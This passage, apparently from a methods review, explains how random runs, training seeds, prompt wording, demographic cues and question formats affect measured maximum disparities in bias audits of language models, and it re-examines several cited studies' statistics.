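| Runs | Average of the runs' maximum disparities | Maximum disparity of the averaged group means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 2 | 6.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 6.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 6.5 points | 0.7 points |

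Averaging each religion's scores across runs before calculating the disparity lets random errors partly cancel, so the expected gap due to chance falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. Averaging the maximum disparities from separate runs doesn't reduce this gap, because each maximum compares whichever religions happened to score highest and lowest in that run.

Averaging the maxima also makes a false result look precise. For a model with no demographic bias, the maximum disparity varies between runs with a standard deviation of only about 1.7 points. After ten typical runs, a 95% interval for the average would be about 5.3 to 7.7 points, far above zero.

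Averaging over runs before taking the maximum removes only the variation between runs. Suppose the model favours different religions on different applications, enough to give each pair's gap the 10-point spread assumed earlier, but treats all religions equally on average across many applications. As more runs are averaged, the expected maximum disparity for 200 applications would level off at about 1.5 points. Further runs on the same applications would tend to show the same religion as worst treated, but a new set of applications would probably show a different one.

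Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked six models the same questions from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark, at temperature 1. The questions were about people who differed in two attributes, such as race and gender. The models varied in how consistently they answered, including how consistently they gave stereotyped answers, and none was reliably both fair and consistent.

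### Generated prompts and judge models

Some audits use a language model to write the test prompts, which adds another random step. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for biases that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning. One language model reads sample applications and suggests concepts that might affect a decision, such as gender or formal writing. Another rewrites each application in two versions, one that promotes the concept and one that removes or reverses it. The model under test then decides on both. The search reports a concept if it significantly changes the decisions and the model seldom mentions it as a reason.

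The researchers tested how much the rewriting matters by generating new versions for nine concepts from a hiring task with three different seeds, using about 1,336 résumés each time. They ran the model under test, Google's Gemma 3 12B, at temperature 0 to keep its own randomness out of the comparison. The standard deviation of an effect across the three seeds averaged 0.64 percentage points, and all nine effects kept the same sign.

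The direction of these effects is therefore fairly certain, but their size is less certain, because the nine effects averaged only about 1.9 points. The effect of race was steady, at between 2.0 and 2.3 points in favour of Black applicants. On one measure of gender, women were ahead by 2.0 points with two of the seeds and by 0.2 with the third. All three sets of versions came from the same instructions and the same writing model, so comparing seeds would not reveal a flaw common to all of them.

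Arcuschin and colleagues also ran the whole search five times on loan applications, again with Gemma 3 12B. The search found a gender bias every time and a preference for fluent English in four runs, but a preference for minority applicants in only two. No two runs found opposite biases. A single search may miss a real bias, either because it never suggests that bias or because the evidence doesn't meet the strict significance threshold.

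A judge model that scores the responses can introduce variation too. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that judges can change their verdicts between identical calls at temperature 0. The researchers' own study compared question-answering systems rather than demographic groups. Some grades changed when they removed a record of earlier checks from what the judge saw, although the answers were the same.

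An auditor can measure a judge's random variation by having it score the same responses several times, and reduce it by averaging the scores. Averaging doesn't correct a consistent error. When OpenAI studied how ChatGPT responds to users' names, its judge's ratings agreed poorly with human ratings on comparisons between Hispanic and White names, and averaging repeated scores would not have fixed that.

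### Training the same model again

Training also involves chance. A seed can determine the model's starting values and the order of the training data, so two models trained the same way with different seeds can end up with different biases.

The most detailed recent measurement concerns speech recognition, not text. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, took a model that turns speech into text and trained it further on 460 hours of recordings, six times with different seeds. All six began from the same released model, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and some random switching-off of parts of the model during training. They measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words that the model gets wrong, for each demographic group. Their main metric was the normalized gap:

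normalized gap = (highest group's error rate − lowest group's error rate) / overall error rate

This is the maximum disparity divided by the overall error rate. Across the seeds, the normalized gap between ethnic groups had a standard deviation of 0.108. The difference between two independently trained systems has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so two systems that each had a single training run would have to differ by more than

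1.96 × √2 × 0.108 = 0.30

before the difference exceeded what the seed alone could plausibly produce. If the overall error rate were 10%, that would be a difference of 3 percentage points between the two systems' gaps.

Ginjala and colleagues warn that six runs estimate the spread only to within an order of magnitude. If the normalized gap is normally distributed across trainings, a 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from about 0.07 to 0.26, which would put the threshold anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. They also varied how strongly the model compressed the audio. In a grid of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the ethnicity gap, but compression accounted for about 90% of the variation in the gender and age gaps.

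More test data doesn't solve this problem. Enlarging a test set of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 made the interval around one system's ratio of highest to lowest error rate nine times narrower, but hardly changed the spread between seeds. Ordinary quality checks didn't reveal the problem. The six systems' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on new recordings of the kind used in training, but differed by up to 8.57 points on a more varied collection.

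The closest evidence on text models comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten copies of Pythia 410M, a small open model, trained from scratch with different seeds. The two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence that reverses the stereotype. The overall scores were fairly stable, with standard deviations of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. But the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%, a spread of 19.4 points, compared with 3.9 for the benchmark as a whole.

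Yahia and colleagues correctly conclude that an overall score can hide larger differences within individual types of bias, but the number of test items explains much of the contrast. The physical appearance category has only 72 sentence pairs, so its entire range is a difference of 14 pairs, or about 19 percentage points. The share of heads in ten sets of 72 coin tosses would typically span about 18 points. The result is therefore weak evidence that training seeds affect this stereotype more than others, and better evidence against ranking models on a category this small after training each one once.

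They also found that choosing a good seed does not reliably reduce bias. The copy with the most neutral score on CrowS-Pairs was not the most neutral on StereoSet. Neither benchmark tests decisions about people, so these spreads can't be applied to approval rates.

Older studies of smaller models also found that bias scores vary with the training seed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared versions of the language model BERT trained with different seeds, using a measure of gender bias in how a system matches pronouns to occupations. The measure averaged 0.45, and the standard deviation of the versions' averages was 0.11, about twice the 0.05 expected if the pre-training seed made no difference. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022), bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between models trained with different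 seeds.

The random seed sometimes has little effect. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) further trained a Llama model on two datasets, using three seeds for each. The average bias score over 24 groups differed by 0.38 between the datasets, while its standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.024. This score measures the model's internal representations, not its decisions. The dataset clearly affected it more than the seed did, but the same may not be true of the gap between the two most extreme groups, because an average over 24 groups is steadier than a maximum.

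### Separating steady bias from volatility

A model that always prefers men for a job and a model that prefers men in some contexts and women in others could have the same average score for unfairness. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Volatility*, split such a score into two parts. For each occupation and sentence, they compare the model's probability of a male word with the fair value of 50%. With two genders, the stereotype score is

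s = 2 × P(male) − 1

which runs from −1 (always female) to +1 (always male). The total risk is the average of abs(s) over sentences. The bias risk is abs(average of s), and the volatility risk is the total minus the bias risk.

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 90% in one sentence about doctors and 30% in another. The scores are +0.8 and −0.4. The total risk is the average of their absolute values, 0.6, and the bias risk is the absolute value of their average, 0.2. The volatility risk is the difference between the two risks, 0.4. These two orders of averaging also gave different results for repeated runs.

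Liu and colleagues read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so their volatility measures variation between contexts, not between repeated runs. Across 12 models, most of them small or old by current standards, steady bias made up most of the risk. Llama 2, for example, had a bias risk of 0.700 and a volatility risk of 0.008. Versions of Llama 2 trained on human feedback had less bias but more volatility than the base versions.

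The definition of volatility risk could explain that last result. The volatility risk is zero whenever the model favors the same gender in every sentence, even if its probability of "he" varies between 55% and 95%. Reducing a strong male bias brings more sentences close to 50%, and some will cross to the female side, so the volatility risk can rise even if the model's answers vary no more than before. Using the standard deviation of s instead would avoid this problem.

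Yang (2025), in *Malice, inequality, instability, or ignorance?*, proposes a finer division into four parts: overall bias, variation between groups, variation between contexts, and randomness in word choice. The last two correspond to the prompt and run parts of the variance formula. More runs will average out random word choice in an audit, but a bias that depends on context calls for separate results for each kind of application.

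Volatility can itself be unfair. Suppose a model approves strong Christian applications 90% of the time and weak ones 10% of the time, but approves every Hindu application 50% of the time. If strong and weak applications are equally common, both groups have an approval rate of 50% and the maximum disparity is zero, yet a Hindu applicant's qualifications make no difference. Repeated runs would reveal this, because the answers for Hindu applicants would change far more often. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) measures how much responses vary within each group as well as the differences between groups.

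### Choosing the number of runs

Two runs of each prompt are enough for a first estimate of σ²_run, the variance between repeated runs. For a yes/no outcome, σ²_run is half the share of prompts on which the two runs disagree. If the loan model's answer changes between runs on 18% of applications, σ²_run is 0.09. To estimate σ²_prompt, the auditor averages the two answers to each prompt, takes the variance of those averages, and subtracts σ²_run/2.

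Miller recommends adding runs until the run part is much smaller than the prompt part. For a group mean in the loan example, the run part is already smaller than the prompt part after one run. For a gap on shared applications, the two are equal at 18 runs. If new applications are easy to write, the auditor should collect the same number of responses from them instead of from more runs, because new applications reduce both parts.

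When the answer is a single word, the auditor can often avoid repeated runs by recording the probability of "yes", as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude 2.0. This removes the randomness of sampling an answer. It doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, because the probability then depends on the sampled reasoning.

The error bars should come from one average per prompt. Ten runs of 200 applications produce 2,000 responses per group, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points for a group mean, when the correct figure is 2.9. To support a claim about a training method, the developer needs several trained models and should count each one as a single observation, however many responses it produced.

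## How prompts, names and question formats change the result

More runs and applications make an estimate more precise only for the kind of case the auditor tested. Suppose 2,000 car loan applications show that the model approves Hindu applicants 3 percentage points less often than Christian ones, with a 95% interval from 1 to 5 points. That interval applies to similar car loan applications, but not to mortgages, applicants whose names suggest their religion, or a bank that asks the model to rank applicants instead of approving them one at a time. The variance formula doesn't account for these differences because it assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the cases that matter.

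An auditor can include all these variations in one audit, but averaging over them can cancel out opposite gaps, as in the earlier example of car loans and mortgages.

### One model and four kinds of prompt

Both problems appear in the audit in *Position*, which varied the prompts but used a single small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each prompt stated that a person was a Christian man, a Muslim man, a Christian woman or a Muslim woman. In the four families of prompts, the model had to describe the person as a job applicant, continue a story about them, explain a workplace incident, or write a hiring memo for a human resources (HR) department. Each family had five wordings and four occupations, so every group had 80 prompts. The model answered each prompt ten times, half at a low temperature and half at a higher one.

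A program then searched the responses for 12 "stereotype" words. Some are plainly hostile, such as "fanatical", but the list also includes "quiet", "traditional" and "emotional". The table gives the percentage of responses that contain at least one.

| Prompt family | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women | Maximum disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 points |
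| Story | 21.0 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 9.5 points |
| Workplace incident | 4.0 | 13.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 points |
| HR memo | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 points |
| All prompts | 8.0 | 10.4 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.1 points |

The paper applies a rule that flags the model if any group's rate is above 5%. All four groups exceed this limit with story prompts, but none does with HR memos. An auditor who used only one of these prompt families could therefore have flagged the model or not, depending on which one they chose.

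A passage in the paper's appendix contradicts this by putting the HR-memo rate for Muslim women at 6.5%, which would trigger the flag. The appendix's table gives 1.0% for Muslim women and shows 6.5% for Christian men in the job-applicant prompts. The rates in the table average to the published overall rates, so the mistake is almost certainly in the passage.

The flag also depends on how often the words appear overall, not on the gap between groups. Stories contained more of these words for every group, perhaps because they were longer and "quiet" is common in stories. The largest gap was in the workplace incidents, where two of the four groups were below the limit.

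Averaging over prompt families or occupations hid gaps in opposite directions. Muslim men's rate was 5 points below Christian men's in the job-applicant prompts and 9 points above it in the workplace incidents, but only 2.4 points above it overall. It was 9 points higher than Christian men's when the person was a CEO and 9.5 points lower when he was a nurse. The measure for titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." had the audit's largest overall gap, with a maximum disparity of 6 points over all prompts and 24 points in HR memos.

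Chance could explain some of these gaps. With four groups and an overall rate of about 7.6%, the average gap from chance alone would be 1.9 points if all 800 responses per group were independent. If the ten responses to a prompt always agreed, each group would have only 80 independent responses, and the average chance gap would be 6.1 points. The observed gap of 5.1 points lies between the two, so we can't tell from the published tables whether chance explains it. The researchers released the responses, so anyone could run a permutation test on them. The reversals need the same check, because each group had only 20 prompts per family.

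A second test in the paper is weaker evidence. It asked a Mistral model to guess which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was the manager. With one version of the prompt, the model chose Elena 50% of the time and Philippe 26% at a low temperature, but Elena 26% and Philippe 28% at a higher one. The paper describes this as a change of verdict. But each pair of figures comes from 50 responses, and the change in Elena's lead is only about 1.6 standard errors, even assuming all the responses were independent.

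### How many wordings to use

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured how much an audit improves when it uses more prompts without collecting more responses. They asked eight models about 200 stereotyped statements and calculated the share each model endorsed. The 401 prompt templates varied in task, wording, tone and the role the model had to play.

Rewording questions without changing their meaning had a moderate effect. Across five equivalent wordings, the models changed their answer on 17.1% of the statements. Some answers would have changed even without rewording, so Gan and colleagues also repeated identical questions for a subset of the statements. With three attempts each, 10.5% of answers changed when the wording varied and 6.3% when it stayed the same, even at temperature 0.

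They then compared ways of allocating 200 responses per model. For each allocation, they drew 10,000 samples from the existing responses and measured how much the score differed from the average over 360 of the templates.

| How the audit used its 200 responses | Average error | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template for all 200 statements | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 points | 4.8% |
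| A planned share for each of 18 conditions | 1.75 points | 5.5% |

Spreading the responses over many templates removed most of the error, and carefully planning how to spread them removed almost no more. This is another reason to write more templates before adding more runs. The exact figures depend on the templates Gan and colleagues chose, which include unusual ones, such as prompts with an indignant tone. Their score is also a rate of endorsement, not a gap between groups, so a new wording that raises the outcome equally for all groups would change their score but not the maximum disparity.

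*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had models rate the warmth and competence of people with 34 regional identities, first in Chinese and then in English. One model, GLM-5.2, gave lower ratings in English, by an average of 0.47 for warmth and 0.74 for competence. But the order of the groups was similar in both languages, with rank correlations of at least 0.75 for every model. This suggests that the overall pattern is fairly stable across languages, though a maximum may be less so, because a correlation of 0.75 still allows a different group to come last.

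Some findings hold when the prompt is reworded. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested two commercial models for bias in how they rate the people of different places on qualities such as intelligence and morality. It repeated the ratings for 500 locations with four other versions of the prompt, including one that reversed the scale. Neither model showed weaker bias under the original wording alone, as might have happened if a developer had trained the model to pass that particular test.

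### Names, dialect and other cues

The auditor also has to choose how to indicate the user's group to the model. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cue. These were the user's first name, a note such as "User is a Black male", an earlier conversation with a person from the group and, for race only, a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2) answered 14.8 million requests for advice about healthcare, salaries and the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

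For each of the nine combinations of model and topic, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight. Two auditors who used different cues could therefore test the same model on the same questions and reach opposite conclusions about which group it favours. However, all the racial ratios were fairly close to 1, ranging from 0.92 to 1.08.

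They also estimate that an audit with only one cue would get the direction wrong in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, assuming the majority of cues is right. This estimate is harder to interpret because, in two of the nine combinations for race, five of the eight versions of the cue disagreed with the supposed majority, which is impossible in a simple vote between two directions. The majority of cues could also be wrong.

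The cues differ in more than the group they suggest. A conversation adds hundreds of words on some other topic, and a translation into dialect rewrites the request itself. With no matching White dialect, the dialect cue compares Black speech with standard English. The researchers attached the same 50 sets of conversations to every request, so the intervals for the conversation cue are too narrow unless they account for this reuse.

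A cue may also fail to convey the group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified over 99% of users described as Black in a note, but only 9% to 36% of those with names typical of Black Americans, depending on the list of names. From earlier conversations, every model identified fewer than 2%. Names and conversations also produced the smallest racial gaps. A small gap in a name-based audit could therefore mean that the model treats the groups alike, or that it didn't infer the group from the name. However, OLMo2's answers had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, even though it never guessed "Black" from dialect. Asking a model to guess the group is therefore a useful check on a cue, but it doesn't reveal all of the cue's effects.

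To see whether randomness could explain the differences between cues, the researchers ran GPT-5.2 five times on 150 requests for each topic and cue. They report that variation between runs was 5 to 18 times smaller than the spread between cues. These ratios compare the range of eight averages with the standard deviation of one average. Eight averages that differed only by chance would have an expected range of about 2.8 standard deviations, so the ratio of 5, for legal advice, is weaker evidence than it seems. The cues still appear to affect the advice, but the spread measures differences in the average answer for each cue, not the gap between Black and White users. In legal advice, that gap was at most a point or two for GPT-5.2, while the average for a single cue could vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The rerun was too small to test whether the gaps are stable.

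In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with six cues and seven models. Responses to different cues were highly correlated, but the choice of cue could change the findings about bias. Tonneau and colleagues advise auditors to use several cues that real users would give, and to report the result for each cue along with the range. Pooling results across cues would let opposite gaps cancel, as pooling across prompts does.

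### Ratings, rankings and ties

Earlier audits had disagreed about whether models favour or penalise minorities. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether question format could explain the disagreement. Its 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education used names to suggest the person's race and gender. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests against each other, and divided $10,000 among them.

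In the ratings, minority claimants scored slightly higher than White ones, by 0.09 points for Black claimants, 0.06 for Hispanic claimants and 0.05 for Asian claimants, and all three 95% intervals excluded zero. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White ones (interval 0.017 to 0.116), which is equivalent to losing one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, but the interval included zero, and there was no detectable effect for Black claimants. The evidence that the effect reversed direction therefore comes mainly from the Asian result, which would barely pass a Bonferroni correction for the six racial comparisons in the two formats.

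Lukk also varied how obvious the test was. In a "transparent" set, the requests differed only in the names. In a "disguised" set, each person also had a different problem, and the study rotated the names so that every race appeared with each problem equally often. When asked to divide money, the typical model gave everyone the same amount in all the transparent sets that varied race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average absolute racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of that rise is probably estimation bias, because chance can create racial gaps only when shares are unequal. Still, a maximum disparity of zero in a transparent audit is poor evidence about how a model would treat people whose circumstances differ.

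Whether a prompt allows ties matters most when the candidates are nearly identical. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had nine open models choose between pairs of résumés that differed only in a short section on interests and community activities. When the models had to pick one, the selection-rate ratio in one comparison with Anglo-Australian candidates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

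Chen and Xiao call the ratio of 0.39 spurious, partly because the models tended to pick whichever résumé came first. But if each pair appeared in both orders, as in their main comparisons, that tendency would cancel out and could not produce a gap. The models may have had a slight preference for one group that emerged only when they had to choose. An employer with a single vacancy also has to choose, so the forced-choice result is the better guide for that use, but it would be badly misleading for a tool that scores each applicant separately. In the study's scoring task, the scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

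### A retest in hiring, lending and triage

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, accepted or rejected, and ranked people in hiring, lending and medical triage. The requests used 12 base profiles in each domain and 40 names. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of domain, format and group (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). None was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

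The researchers used equivalence tests to put limits on the gaps, with Lukk's published gaps as the margins. They also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For a planted gap of 0.05, the estimate was 0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. This check shows that the method works for large gaps, but gives little support for using it on gaps as small as the ones in dispute.

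The researchers also ran some of Lukk's original requests through their own five models. The table compares the results, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean a difference in favour of the minority group.

| Decision | Rating gap, Black minus White | Ranking gap, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Aid, Lukk's 14 models | +0.090 (0.05 to 0.14) | Asian–White: −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |
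| Aid, rerun on five models | +0.193 (−0.133 to 0.544) | Asian–White: −0.064 (−0.173 to 0.044) |
| Hiring | +0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | Black–White: +0.008 (−0.044 to 0.060) |
| Lending | +0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) | Smallest detectable gap: 0.132 |
| Triage | +0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) | Smallest detectable gap: 0.232 |

The two studies' ratings results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The gap in hiring is only 1.3 standard errors smaller than Lukk's. The equivalence test uses a 90% interval with an upper limit of 0.084 for hiring, so it narrowly excludes a gap of 0.090 but not one of 0.06 or 0.07, which would also be consistent with Lukk's interval. In lending, the ratings favoured Black applicants by a similar amount. A small advantage for Black applicants in ratings is plausible in aid, hiring and lending, but there is no sign of one in triage.

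The rankings are harder to compare because the studies emphasise different groups. The planned main test was whether the Black–White gap in hiring reverses between ratings and rankings. Lukk had found no penalty for Black claimants in rankings, so failing to find one in hiring doesn't contradict that study. After seeing the first results, the researchers collected 600 more sets of hiring candidates, which they disclose was not part of the plan. With the extra data they could exclude a Black–White gap larger than 0.052 positions in either direction. They describe this as a limit on any ranking penalty in hiring, but the test covers only Black and White candidates, and its margin of 0.067 comes from Lukk's Asian–White gap. The extra rankings also included Asian names, so the released responses should allow an Asian–White test. In lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to detect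 or exclude a gap of that size.

### Why the two studies might differ

Unlike Lukk's study, the retest allowed tied rankings. The retest's researchers suggest that forcing models to choose an order may have caused part of the reversal. Lukk's data make this unlikely for the disguised sets. Models could have divided the money equally in those sets but hardly ever did, so they would probably not have declared many ties either. The Asian–White penalty was also larger in the disguised sets (0.075 positions) than in the transparent ones (0.050), where models were most inclined to treat everyone the same. Some models gave tied ranks despite the rules, but counting those answers changed Lukk's estimates by at most 0.002 positions.

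The difference in quality between candidates is a better explanation. Lukk's disguised requests described problems of roughly similar merit, so a slight preference for a name could change the ranking. The retest's disguised sets mixed four levels of quality. If a strong candidate always beats a weak one, a slight preference for a name will rarely change the ranking. The domain could also matter, since models may have learned to be more careful about race in hiring than in charity. The two studies also used different models. Neither study can separate these explanations.

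The partial rerun is consistent with both Lukk's findings and no bias. Both of its estimates point in the same direction as Lukk's, and the ranking estimate is nearly identical, but both intervals are wide and include zero.

The retest also found that candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, more than the Asian–White gap that prompted the study. If an audit always listed White candidates first, this advantage would look like racial bias, so auditors need to rotate the order. In the study's own test of wording, a scheduling error created a large apparent penalty for Black names by putting them on weaker applications. With one reworded instruction, Black names had an average rating of 3.01 and White names 3.43, but the weaker applications had scored 0.43 points lower under the original instruction too. Comparing the same applications reduced the effect of the new wording to −0.01. An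 auditor who tests only a sample of the possible combinations should check that every group received the same applications.

### What a report must state

*Position* proposes that developers and researchers publish a "Fairness Card" with any claim about a generative model's fairness. The card has eight required fields, including the groups, the prompts, the settings, the treatment of refusals, the scoring method and the rule for deciding whether the model passes. It covers most of what a reader needs to compare two maxima, but it doesn't require the gap expected by chance. The table adds this gap and shows why each item matters.

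| What to state | Why the maximum depends on it |
|---|---|
| Model version, dates, temperature and any standing instructions | The same model name can refer to different behaviour |
| Attributes, and the number of groups in each | More groups produce a larger gap by chance |
| Exact cues, and the number of names per group | Different cues can reverse the gap, and some barely convey the group |
| Kinds of prompt, the number of each and their weights in the average | Opposite gaps can cancel |
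| Question format, order of candidates and rule for ties | A forced choice can reveal or create a gap that ratings lack |
| Treatment of refusals | Dropping them can hide the largest gap |
| Baseline, formula and order of averaging | The same group means can give different maxima |
| Responses per group, runs per prompt and the gap expected by chance | Small or repetitive samples inflate the maximum |

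Critics of disclosure standards worry that companies will fill in the form and carry on as before. The proposal concedes that a developer could choose flattering prompts and disclose them accurately. Publishing a plan before the audit or letting someone outside the company choose the prompts makes that harder. Even complete disclosure can't make the results of mismatched audits comparable. If one audit used four groups and story prompts while another used ten groups and hiring decisions, the descriptions would only let readers see that the two maxima shouldn't be compared. To compare two models, the auditor has to give both the same prompts, cues and format.

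The maximum disparity in the Qwen audit could be reported usefully in a few lines. Of the four groups, Muslim men had the highest share of responses containing stereotype words (10.4%) and Muslim women the lowest (5.3%), a gap of 5.1 points. When the four kinds of prompt are taken separately, the largest gap ranged from 3.5 to 11.5 points, and the highest and lowest groups changed. Each group had 80 prompts with ten responses each, and the prompts stated religion and gender outright. Chance alone would produce an average gap of 1.9 to 6.1 points, depending on how similar the responses to the same prompt were.
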